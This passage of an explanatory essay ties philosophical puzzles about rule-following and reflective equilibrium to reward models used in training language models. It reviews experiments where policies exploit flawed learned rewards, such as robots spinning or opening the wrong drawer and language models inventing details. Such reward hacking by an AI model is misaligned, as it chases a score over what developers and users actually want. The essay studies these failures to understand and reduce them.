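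David Lewis wanted a standard that didn't depend on anyone's habits. If any set of things at all counts as sharing a property, then there are far too many properties to draw useful distinctions. Such properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well", in Lewis's phrase from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*. Lewis held that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things which share them really resemble one another, and that others are natural to a lesser degree. In Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, naturalness also helps to settle what words mean. If two interpretations of a word are otherwise equal, one that assigns it an ordinary colour is better than one that assigns it grueness, although we can still refer to grueness. People often summarise this theory as "meaning is use plus naturalness",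 but *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the slogan is only a fallible heuristic.

Lewis also explains why simplicity alone is not enough. For any theory, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory holds. The whole theory then fits into one short axiom, "everything is F". Comparisons of simplicity are therefore meaningless until we restrict the vocabulary, and Lewis restricts it to words for perfectly natural properties. He admits that even then, explaining what makes one formulation simpler than another is a difficult and unsolved problem.

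A reward model can only express rules in terms of what its base model represents. If one of the numbers that the base model passes to the head tracked a bizarre property of answers, the head could implement a bizarre rule by giving that number a large weight, and the rule would be as simple for the network as any other. Nobody has a list of natural properties to restrict the network to.

Such a list might not help anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* ranks being green as more natural than being grue, and addition as more natural than quaddition, as one would hope. But it also ranks consisting entirely of carbon dioxide molecules as more natural than being a cappuccino. Being a cappuccino depends a lot on human customs and purposes, and so does being a helpful answer. Having a certain number of words is more like consisting of carbon dioxide. If we chose between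 a rule that rewards helpfulness and one that rewards word count by how natural they are, we would probably choose word count.

So entrenchment, naturalness and simplicity all give some reason to expect that a reward model won't learn a grue-like rule, but little reason to expect that it won't learn a spurious one. Kripke separately objected to using simplicity against quus. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for those hypotheses to describe.

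### Dispositions

The most popular reply to Kripke appeals to dispositions. On this view, a person who has never added 68 and 57 can still mean addition by "plus", because they would have answered 125 if asked.

Kripke objects first that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that nobody could take them in before dying, so a person's dispositions can't distinguish addition from a function that agrees with it on all manageable numbers and gives 5 for the rest. Kripke rejects an appeal to what the person would answer with a bigger brain and a longer life, because we have no idea what such a person would do, and they might go insane. He also considers someone who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6, and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that this person means plus and keeps making a mistake, but we can't if meaning is just whatever the person is disposed to answer, because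 then the answers define the function. This reflects the objection Kripke regards as basic, which is that a person's dispositions describe what they will say but don't determine what they ought to say, as a rule does.

The finitude objection hardly matters for reward models, because developers only care about outputs short enough for the network to process. The objection about mistakes matters a great deal. If a network scores padded answers highly, its implied rule favours padding. This is an error only by comparison with the intended rule, because nothing in the network marks it as one. Similarly, if a judge consistently prefers padded answers, we can't tell from the choices alone whether the judge values the extra words or fails to notice that they add nothing.

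The definition of an absurd rule is itself dispositional, since it refers to verdicts that judges would immediately reject. It is easy to apply because one can show people the verdict, but it also means that people can be wrong about what is absurd. For example, a judge with thirty seconds to read a correct but surprising proof might mistake it for nonsense.

The solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact inside the speaker that determines what they mean. We may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases, and we correct them if they ever say that 68 + 57 is 5. Correction depends on other people seeing the new answer. A preference dataset is fixed once the developers have collected it, so if a reward model misjudges a new kind of output, nobody corrects it unless someone decides to look.

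### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

If judgments can be mistaken, a rule that fits all of them may be worse than one that doesn't. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called his method for proceeding in this situation reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, reflective equilibrium has become the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

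Reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, which are moral judgments that people make when they are reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the outcome. A person then looks for principles that explain these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) gives an example from Rawls. It may seem plausible that whatever the majority wants is just, but this principle would permit a majority to suppress a minority's religion. Rawls is more confident that people have a right to freedom of conscience, so the principle has to change. In other cases a person might keep an attractive principle and give up the judgment. Rawls describes even the firmest convictions as only "provisional fixed points".

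Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction. Narrow reflective equilibrium looks for principles that match a person's initial judgments, after smoothing out a few irregularities. Wide reflective equilibrium also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about what a person is, how societies work, and what morality is for. In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979), Daniels criticizes the common view that a moral theory consists of judgments plus the principles that account for them. He says this "two-tiered view" has helped make the problem of justification intractable, unless one is willing to give the judgments a privileged status. If we have only judgments and a principle that fits them, we can defend the principle only by insisting that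 the judgments are right, and even that doesn't help if several principles fit.

### The independence constraint

Adding a background theory doesn't automatically help, since someone might believe it only because of the judgments in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example. Suppose I feel sure that no one should be very badly off, and I adopt a principle of justice that says so. To support the principle, I add two theories. One holds that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and the other that nobody is really responsible for their choices. Together they imply my principle. But I inferred the second theory from my conviction that no one should be very badly off, so the principle still rests on that conviction alone.

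Daniels's independence constraint therefore requires background theories to support a principle "on grounds to some degree independent" of how well it matches the judgments. Without such support, the theories offer no gain over narrow equilibrium. They can draw on moral judgments, but these must be different from the ones the principle is matched against. Daniels argued that Rawls's theory meets this constraint because its account of persons and of the role of morality does more than redescribe the judgments behind its principles of justice.

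Daniels worried that a principle which merely fits our judgments might be an accidental generalisation. Everyone on a bus may be under fifty, but that gives us no reason to expect the next passenger to be. We do have reason to expect the next piece of metal to expand when heated, partly because this generalisation connects with much else we know about heat. Lewis similarly distinguishes laws of nature from accidental regularities by whether they belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information.

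In the example where the longer answer always wins, we know that length went along with quality because the writers used more words when they had more to say. That connection fails for a policy rewarded for length, which has another reason to write more. We therefore have a reason not to rely on "longer is better", and it comes from knowing why answers get long rather than from the labels.

Some philosophers think the constraint is unnecessary. Michael DePaul argues that anyone who invents background beliefs to suit their judgments isn't really following the method, and that considering enough cases would expose accidental generalisations anyway. Margaret Holmgren suggests that combining more cases with background theories may work better than either alone. Preference labels give some support to Holmgren's view. More cases help only if the rival rules disagree about them. For example, someone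 has to find short good answers and long bad ones, and they would only think to do so if they already suspected that length was the problem. Background knowledge helps people choose the new cases, which then show which rule is right.

### How far the comparison with reward models goes

A reward model that developers assess only by its fit to preference labels resembles a principle in narrow reflective equilibrium. The labels correspond to the judgments, and the model's implied rule corresponds to the principle. High held-out accuracy doesn't make the equilibrium wide, because the held-out labels are more judgments of the same kind.

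Reward model training lacks some safeguards of narrow reflective equilibrium. A philosopher who notices that one judgment conflicts with an otherwise excellent principle can reconsider the judgment. Training changes only the network's weights, so a mistaken label keeps affecting the loss until a person removes it. Labels also don't have to meet Rawls's conditions for considered judgments, and a tired annotator's choice normally counts as much as a careful one's.

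The biggest difference is that nobody states the reward model's principle. A philosopher in narrow equilibrium has a stated principle to examine, and would think of a counterexample to "the longer answer is always better" within seconds. A reward model's implied rule exists only as billions of weights, and developers can approve it without knowing what it is. Written rubrics are an attempt to put such standards into words.

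Brophy applies wide reflective equilibrium to language models more generally. In Brophy's account, developers begin with messy human judgments, filter them, propose organising principles, test these against other knowledge, and repeat, roughly as Rawls and Daniels recommend. The main example is Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and refines its own answers using a written list of principles, the constitution. Brophy thinks developers may have arrived at something like this method unintentionally, and that adopting it openly would make alignment easier to justify.

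The comparison is helpful as a description, but Brophy acknowledges its limits. Language models may lack consciousness, emotion and agency, and their workings are opaque. Constitutions also stay fixed while the model learns to apply them, so the process lacks the two-way revision that reflective equilibrium requires. That is a large omission, because a procedure that can't revise its principles in light of judgments isn't reflective equilibrium in either form. Developers can rewrite a constitution between one model and the next, but then any equilibrium is between the developers' own principles and judgments. The resemblance alone is also no evidence that the resulting model has learned the right standard. Brophy offers an argument about method but no experiment comparing models trained in different ways.

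Brophy also likens reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward, to the old worry that reflective equilibrium starts from unreliable intuitions. Some reward hacking comes from bad labels, but a policy can also exploit a reward model whose labels were all correct. The independence constraint is a better match for that second problem, because it would apply even to someone whose moral judgments were all true.

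### Particularism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects the assumption made so far that good judgment follows some principle. On his view, called particularism, a consideration that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from the library. One could add an exception for stolen books, but Dancy doubts that a list of exceptions would ever be complete, and thinks that morally competent people don't need one.

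If Dancy is right, an odd-looking rule need not be a bad one. Extra length improves an explanation of how vaccines work, worsens the answer to a yes-or-no question, and can do either in a legal document. A reward model that handled these cases well might produce a pattern of scores that no one could summarise, and a researcher who expected a neat rule might wrongly conclude that the scores were incoherent. Brophy also takes from particularism the idea that what matters morally depends on context.

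Particularism offers a good objection to rejecting a reward model because its rule is complicated, but a much weaker defence of any particular verdict. A rule is absurd because of the verdicts it gives in individual cases, and particularists think we can judge individual cases. Dancy would also accept that two cases can't differ in value unless some other difference between them explains it. If a reward model scores an answer higher after somebody adds three sentences that tell the reader nothing, a particularist can ask what those sentences contributed in this case. Sometimes they will have contributed something, perhaps by making a blunt reply kinder. If they didn't, the context doesn't justify the higher score.

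Particularism also makes a reward model's fit to its labels less reassuring. If the right verdicts follow a compact rule, a modest number of labels might be enough to identify it. Otherwise, developers can infer less about new cases from the labelled ones and need to check more of the new cases.

### When background theories share the errors

Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that reflective equilibrium only organises the prejudices people start with. Wide equilibrium is meant to answer this by bringing in outside theories, but the same people choose them. Someone who unconsciously treats length as a sign of quality will probably also believe that thorough answers are long, and will find that belief well supported by experience. Checking the labels against it would confirm the mistake.

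Daniels asks for independence only "to some degree", and a partly independent check is better than none, but a shared error limits how much such checks can achieve. Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of bad rules. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 4% of bad rules get past both, and a third check of the same quality would reduce this to under 1%. Now suppose each check still misses 20% in total, but one bad rule in ten gets past every check because it fits a mistaken belief that all the checkers share. About 11% of bad rules then get past two checks, and further checks of this kind can't bring the figure below 10%. Adding one check that doesn't depend on the shared belief would then help more than adding any number of checks that do.

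A better reply is that some background knowledge isn't opinion about which output is better. A program either passes its tests or fails them. Public records show who was president of South Africa on a given date. To find out whether long explanations inform people better, researchers could give long and short ones to different readers and test what they learned. The readers' scores wouldn't depend on which explanation anyone preferred. People still have to choose the test questions, and their prejudices can affect that choice, but a mistaken belief that long explanations teach more would not by itself raise the scores of those who read them.

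Checks of this kind cover only part of what developers want. They can reveal a false answer or a program that crashes, but they are much less useful for judging whether a condolence letter is tactful. For that, the only available evidence may be more human judgment, and developers can at best collect it from different people under better conditions.

### What makes a check independent

For a reward model, the independence constraint requires an independent check, which is a test of the implied rule that does not rely on the same labels, judges or base model that produced the rule. As with Daniels's constraint, this requirement can be met to different degrees.

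To be useful, a check must be reliable as well as independent, and it must cover cases on which the rival rules disagree. A coin toss is independent of everything in the training process, but it is worthless because it is unreliable. A second jeweller who examines more emeralds before 2040 may be independent of the first and very careful, but still can't tell whether emeralds are green or grue, because the two rules agree on every emerald examined before then.

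A second reward model trained on the same dataset as the first is a weak check on it, because both may have learned the same spurious rule from the same coincidence. Held-out accuracy is only a slightly better check, since the held-out labels come from the same collection. When a second reward model gave low scores to the refusals to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, that was evidence against the first model to the extent that the second had learned from different data.

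New labels from the same judges can reveal when a reward model has learned a coincidence in the data. If the judges reliably prefer quality, asking them to compare short good answers with long bad ones will expose a model that just counts words. But the new labels won't expose a mistake that the judges themselves make. If the judges confuse length with quality, their new choices will agree with both the old ones and the reward model. New judges with the same training, instructions and time limit may repeat the mistake. To detect it, developers would need judges with more time or expertise, or a test that doesn't ask for a preference.

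The base model is the easiest of these to overlook, because the check may seem independent. Developers often ask a language model to judge whether the answers a reward model scores highest are really good. If both started from the same base model, they represent text in much the same way, and if that representation makes confident padding look like expertise, both may overrate it. The check is weaker still if the same language model also supplied the original preference labels, because the labels and the check then share a judge as well. Using another company's model removes the most direct connection, but two models that learned from largely the same internet text may still miss some of the same errors.

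## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Nobody can write down exactly what human judges care about, so when a reward model gives an odd score to an output that no one has judged, people can disagree about whether the score is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the intended rule themselves. They write a formula, called the true reward, that scores attempts at a task, and a program uses it to label the better attempt in each pair. They then train a reward model on the labels alone, optimise a policy against that model, and score the resulting policy with the original formula. Checking a policy against the source of the labels would normally be a poor test, but it works here because the formula defines what counts as a good attempt.

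*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that such experiments use synthetic labels because researchers need to score the policy continually during training, and people are too slow and expensive for that. The formula that produces these labels doesn't make the errors people make when they get tired or mistake length for quality. The experiments can therefore show whether bad rules arise when the labels are correct, but not how often human labels lead to bad rules.

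### Three simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this kind. In its Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The true reward for Reacher subtracts points for distance from the target and for strong turning forces at the joints.

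Tien and colleagues produced attempts of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. Comparing 324 attempts with one another gave 52,326 labelled pairs. They trained a small network on these pairs, ran a million steps of reinforcement learning using its scores as the reward, and averaged the results over three random seeds. For comparison, they trained policies directly on the true reward.

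| Task | Test accuracy of the reward model | Success of the policy trained on it | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the labelled attempts, speed had a very weak positive correlation with reward, and the reward model had learned a small bonus for speed. Spinning is much faster than the motion in most of those attempts, so the total bonus exceeded the reward for reaching the target.

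In Feeding, the mistake was about which side of the mouth the spoon was on. Suppose we measure the spoon's position in centimetres along a line that runs from in front of the face, through the mouth at 0, to behind the head. The true reward falls with the distance from the mouth, whichever side the spoon is on. The reward model instead gave higher scores the further the spoon moved along the line. With made-up positions, and ignoring everything else in the reward, the two rules compare like this:

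| Spoon | Position | True rule (minus the distance) | Learned rule (the signed position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well in front of the face | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Close to the face | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | +15 | −15 | +15 |

The two rules agree on every comparison among the first three rows. They can disagree only on attempts that put the spoon behind the head, and hardly any of the labelled attempts did this, because a robot that feeds someone successfully approaches from the front. Optimisation then moved the spoon towards the back of the head, and even behind it.

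This rule is absurd, but it misuses a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, rather than relying on an irrelevant one. The learned reward also depended on other things, and the policy trained on it still fed the person in 60% of attempts.

### Bad rewards and bad training

A policy can do badly because its reward is wrong, or because reinforcement learning failed to find behaviour that scores well under that reward. To tell which had happened, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. If only the training had failed, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher. It scored lower on all three tasks: 3.4 against 45.0 for the spinning arm, 124.0 against 277.2 in Feeding, and 10.3 against 16.6 in Itch Scratching.

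The same test had a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The reward model trained on all 52,326 labels scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward at only 191. The model had therefore learned roughly the right rule, and the poor result came from reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

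Tien and colleagues call the failure on the other tasks reward misidentification, in which a learned reward does well on test labels but produces a bad policy when optimised. It is easily confused with goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct throughout training but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. An agent that collects the coin by running right may keep running right when the coin is moved. Checking that agent's score would reveal the fault, because the correct reward would give it nothing, whereas a misidentified reward gives the bad behaviour a high score. A system can also have both faults, since a policy can learn the wrong goal even from a perfect reward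 model.

### How close the fits were

The labels in these experiments contained no errors, so the true reward agrees with all of them. The learned rewards agreed with 95% to 99% of their training labels on the three main tasks. The true reward therefore fit the labels slightly better than the learned rewards did, but training didn't find it. So these results are evidence about which rules training finds, not examples of labels that both rewards fit equally well.

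On HalfCheetah, a reward model trained on only 780 labels fitted 100.0% of its training pairs and got 97.1% of validation pairs right. It scored the policy trained on it at 1,608 and a better policy at 1,101, while their true rewards were 1,627 and 3,447, so it ranked the two in the wrong order. With more labels the problem went away on HalfCheetah, but on Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching it persisted at every dataset size tested.

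These results do not show how common such failures are, because Tien and colleagues deliberately looked for tasks on which preference learning goes wrong. They also optimised the policies more aggressively than ordinary RLHF does, with no penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

### What made the rewards better or worse

Tien and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds in Reacher, greatly improved the policy, and the policy performed worse as they left in more of these distractors. Removing inputs didn't help in Feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and has to stay.

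Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model was worse. When the reward model for Feeding couldn't see what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts. With the food visible, it succeeded in 97%. The success rate in the main experiment was only 60%, so results on this task evidently depend a lot on the details of the setup. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The policy could therefore do the task without this information, but the reward model needed it to learn from the labels why some attempts were better.

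In Itch Scratching, the inputs contained all the information needed to identify a scratch, but the network failed to combine it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. More labels, a larger network and removing distractors all failed to produce a policy that scratched. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input recording whether a scratch had happened. This supports the earlier point that a rule's simplicity depends on how the inputs represent it.

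Tien and colleagues also tried four kinds of noisy labels, including one that flipped a tenth of the labels at random and one that made mistakes mostly when two attempts were nearly equal in quality. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. In Feeding, a reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one trained on clean labels when a standard distance between rewards was measured on the labelled behaviour (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Larger networks showed the same reversal in one comparison, and extra size helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest dataset.

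Validation accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which reward model would produce a good policy. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also labelled the policy's own behaviour, which adds comparisons where the reward model goes wrong. The policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds, each of which added ten new attempts.

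Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which matter for reinforcement learning. In experiments with language models and a known reward, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little improved the true reward more slowly than several less accurate ones. The model's rule ranked responses correctly, but the small gaps between its scores gave the policy a weak training signal.

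### Planted coincidences

In the robot tasks, the misleading correlations came from how Tien and colleagues generated attempts. Other researchers add such a correlation on purpose, which makes it easier to see whether the reward model has learned it.

Chen and colleagues built six small grid worlds. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. A successful agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so calm water is correlated with success, but the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues also limited poor attempts to at most a tenth of the data, because real datasets contain few serious failures.

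After ordinary training on 300 comparisons, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. In a version with lava, the average true reward over five seeds was 8.7 and the standard deviation 12.8, because some runs learned the goal and others learned to keep the water calm. Out of 25 runs in a further test, six ended with a poor policy. More labels reduced the risk but didn't remove it quickly: 900 comparisons still left some failures, and the results became fairly consistent only at 1,500. (One of the other worlds says little either way. Agents did badly at finding the right door under every method tested, so the planted coincidence may not have been what stopped them.)

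Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested reward models on a spurious cue that had no exceptions in the training data. A robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task's training data the larger cube always had the same colour. The researchers then swapped the colours. An ordinary reward model would be unaffected if it had learned size, but would get almost every pair wrong if it had learned colour.

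| Task | Accuracy with swapped colours, numerical inputs | Accuracy with swapped colours, camera images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Push | 98.7% | 61.0% |
| Place | 83.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 86.7% | 5.3% |

On the Pull task, both versions were 100% accurate before the swap. Afterwards, the version that received images chose the smaller cube about 95% of the time, so it had learned colour almost exclusively. The version that received numbers had mostly learned size. Both rules fit the preferences for the larger cube, so the form of the input determined which rule each version mainly learned. Hwang and colleagues greatly reduced the reliance on colour by training on several tasks and on the judge's stated reasons.

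The same can happen with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models on picking the odd one out of five foods. If every training list contains four fruits and one other food, the rule "pick whatever isn't a fruit" is always right on those lists. Reward models trained this way often did no better than chance (20%) on lists where the four matching foods came from another category.

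### Reward models that start from a pretrained model

Tien's and Chen's networks started from random weights, so their failures don't show whether pretraining would help a reward model pick out the feature that matters.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of each answer's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, and trained a small network on top of a frozen Llama 3 8B model. They varied how strongly the two ratings correlated in the training pairs, then tested on pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

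With a correlation of 0.9 in training, accuracy was 67.6% on similar pairs and 57.8% on conflicting ones. With no correlation, accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5%, presumably because conflicting pairs are harder to judge, so only about half of the ten-point drop is due to the correlation. Pretraining didn't prevent the confusion, though the effect was much milder than with the coloured cubes. The correlation was also imperfect, the fit was far from perfect, and nobody optimised a policy against these reward models.

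When researchers optimise a language model in such experiments, the "true reward" is usually a stronger reward model, called the gold model, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. The gold model may have spurious rules of its own, so the experiment can show only where the weaker model differs from it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on them. They tested each reward model with best-of-n selection, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the largest improvement in the gold score. This improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. If the square-root formula continued to hold, achieving a further gain as large as the one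 between 600 and 300,000 labels would take about 1.2 billion labels.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied what policies learn to do instead of improving. They used two gold models to label pairs of answers, then trained Qwen and Llama reward models on pairs from the same pool. The Qwen model learned faster, so they trained it on fewer pairs to match the two models' accuracy on held-out labels, at 79.8%. They then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Between 41% and 66% of the increase in the reward model's score had no matching increase in the gold score.

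Purely random errors in the reward model would also cause a gap like this, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the gap doesn't prove that the model has learned a spurious rule. The gold score levelled off and never fell much, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

Their other tests do point to specific rules. The Qwen and Llama reward models had the same accuracy but pushed their policies towards opposite faults. When asked about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. The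 starting models had left 10% and 21% of these questions unanswered.

A reward model that fails to penalize a fault is less dangerous than one that rewards it. Neither reward model gave noticeably lower scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, although the gold models did. But this blind spot, unlike some others, didn't get worse, as the policies became no more likely to agree with such suggestions, apparently because agreeing earned them no extra reward.

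### When success and failure rise together

A bad rule can do harm even while the policy gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it against Robometer, a published reward model that judges success from camera images. The simulator records which drawer opened, so the experiment measures the effect of optimisation. It doesn't test which rules are consistent with a set of labels, because Robometer had not learned from labels for this task.

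In simulation, training against Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures from opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% for the starting policy.

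When Robometer compared a success with a failure that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Its overall accuracy, measured on a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, was 85%, but most of those failures hardly moved a drawer and so were easy to recognise.

Under a KL penalty, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer could therefore become more common if it scored higher than the robot's usual fumbling, even if it scored lower than success. Luo and colleagues applied this reasoning to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they used the starting policy's behaviour to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. Training raised the share of decoy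 stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

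## Experiments that train several models on the same labels

When labels come from people, there is no known formula for the correct scores to check a reward model against. Researchers can still train several reward models on the same labels, change one other thing, such as the random seed or the base model, and compare the scores. If the models are about equally accurate on held-out pairs but disagree about other outputs, the labels alone can't have determined which rule they learned, and the disagreement must come from whatever the researchers changed.

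If two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, at least one of them has departed from the intended rule, unless that rule allows either order. The comparison doesn't show which model is right.

### Different random seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of a large collection of web text the model read. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the same labels with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The tasks included summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation helpfully.

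The table shows the average and standard deviation of the 25 models' held-out accuracy, and how often two of the models picked the same answer from 16 options. Two models choosing at random would match about 6% of the time.

| Task | Parameters | Held-out accuracy | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 45% | 70% |
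| Summaries | 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 39% | 65% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 40% | 57% |
| Conversation | 220 million | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 41% | 62% |
| Conversation | 770 million | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 41% | 58% |
| Conversation | 3 billion | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 44% | 55% |

The models were about equally accurate, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time. Even models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed chose different answers in 30% to 45% of cases.

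These figures slightly overstate the disagreement, because the best few of 16 answers may be almost equally good, in which case a trivial difference in scores changes the choice. The scores themselves show a milder disagreement. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above an ordinary one, on average. The advantage was 1.96 points when models from the same pretraining run did the scoring, and 1.68 points when models from other runs did. So the models largely agreed that the chosen summaries were good, but about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when a model from another run scored them.

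Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the models agreed about familiar outputs. If two models were each wrong on 29% of held-out pairs, but never on the same pair, they would disagree on 58% of the held-out pairs.

Optimisation increased the disagreement. During reinforcement learning on the summarising task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries of each post and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Part of the fall may be because the summaries became more alike, and similar summaries are harder to rank consistently. But all the models ranked the same summaries, so this can't explain why models from different pretraining runs agreed less than models from the same run.

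Reward models with similar overall scores can also disagree about a particular kind of question. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five random seeds and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The overall score varied by only about 0.011 between seeds, but the score in the category that tests subtle differences between answers varied by 0.072.

### Averaging the scores of several models

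If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. A group of models combined this way is called an ensemble. Suppose one of five reward models overrates a bad answer by 5 points and the other four score it correctly. With β at 1, optimising against the faulty model alone makes that answer e^5 (about 148) times too likely compared with a correctly scored one. The average of the five overrates it by only 1 point, so the factor falls to e (about 2.7).

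Each network's scores for a prompt can be offset by a different constant. If one network scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the lowest of the five scores will always be that network's. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to try combining the scores by minimum and median as well as by average, so they added a small training penalty that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

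One experiment compared a single 3-billion-parameter reward model with two kinds of ensemble, each averaging the scores of five models. The models in one kind had different pretraining seeds, and those in the other differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The single model and the ensembles each chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 reward model judged whether that choice beat an ordinary summary. The single model's choice won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for the ensemble of pretraining seeds.

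The benefit was much larger when they ran reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models. These are the scores of the resulting policies on the conversation task, again from the larger T5 model:

| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

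The choice of reward made little difference when the penalty was strong. With a weak penalty, the policy trained on a single reward model collapsed, while the policy trained on five models with different pretraining seeds lost only some of its improvement. These results are consistent with each model having its own errors, which affect a policy only after it has moved some distance from its starting point.

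The larger T5 model had learned from the same labels as the models it was judging, so it wasn't a very independent check. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not trained on those labels, to compare answers from policies optimised against the largest reward models. The ensembles still did better than single models, but PaLM 2's comparisons showed more cases than the T5 model's scores had in which further optimisation made the answers worse.

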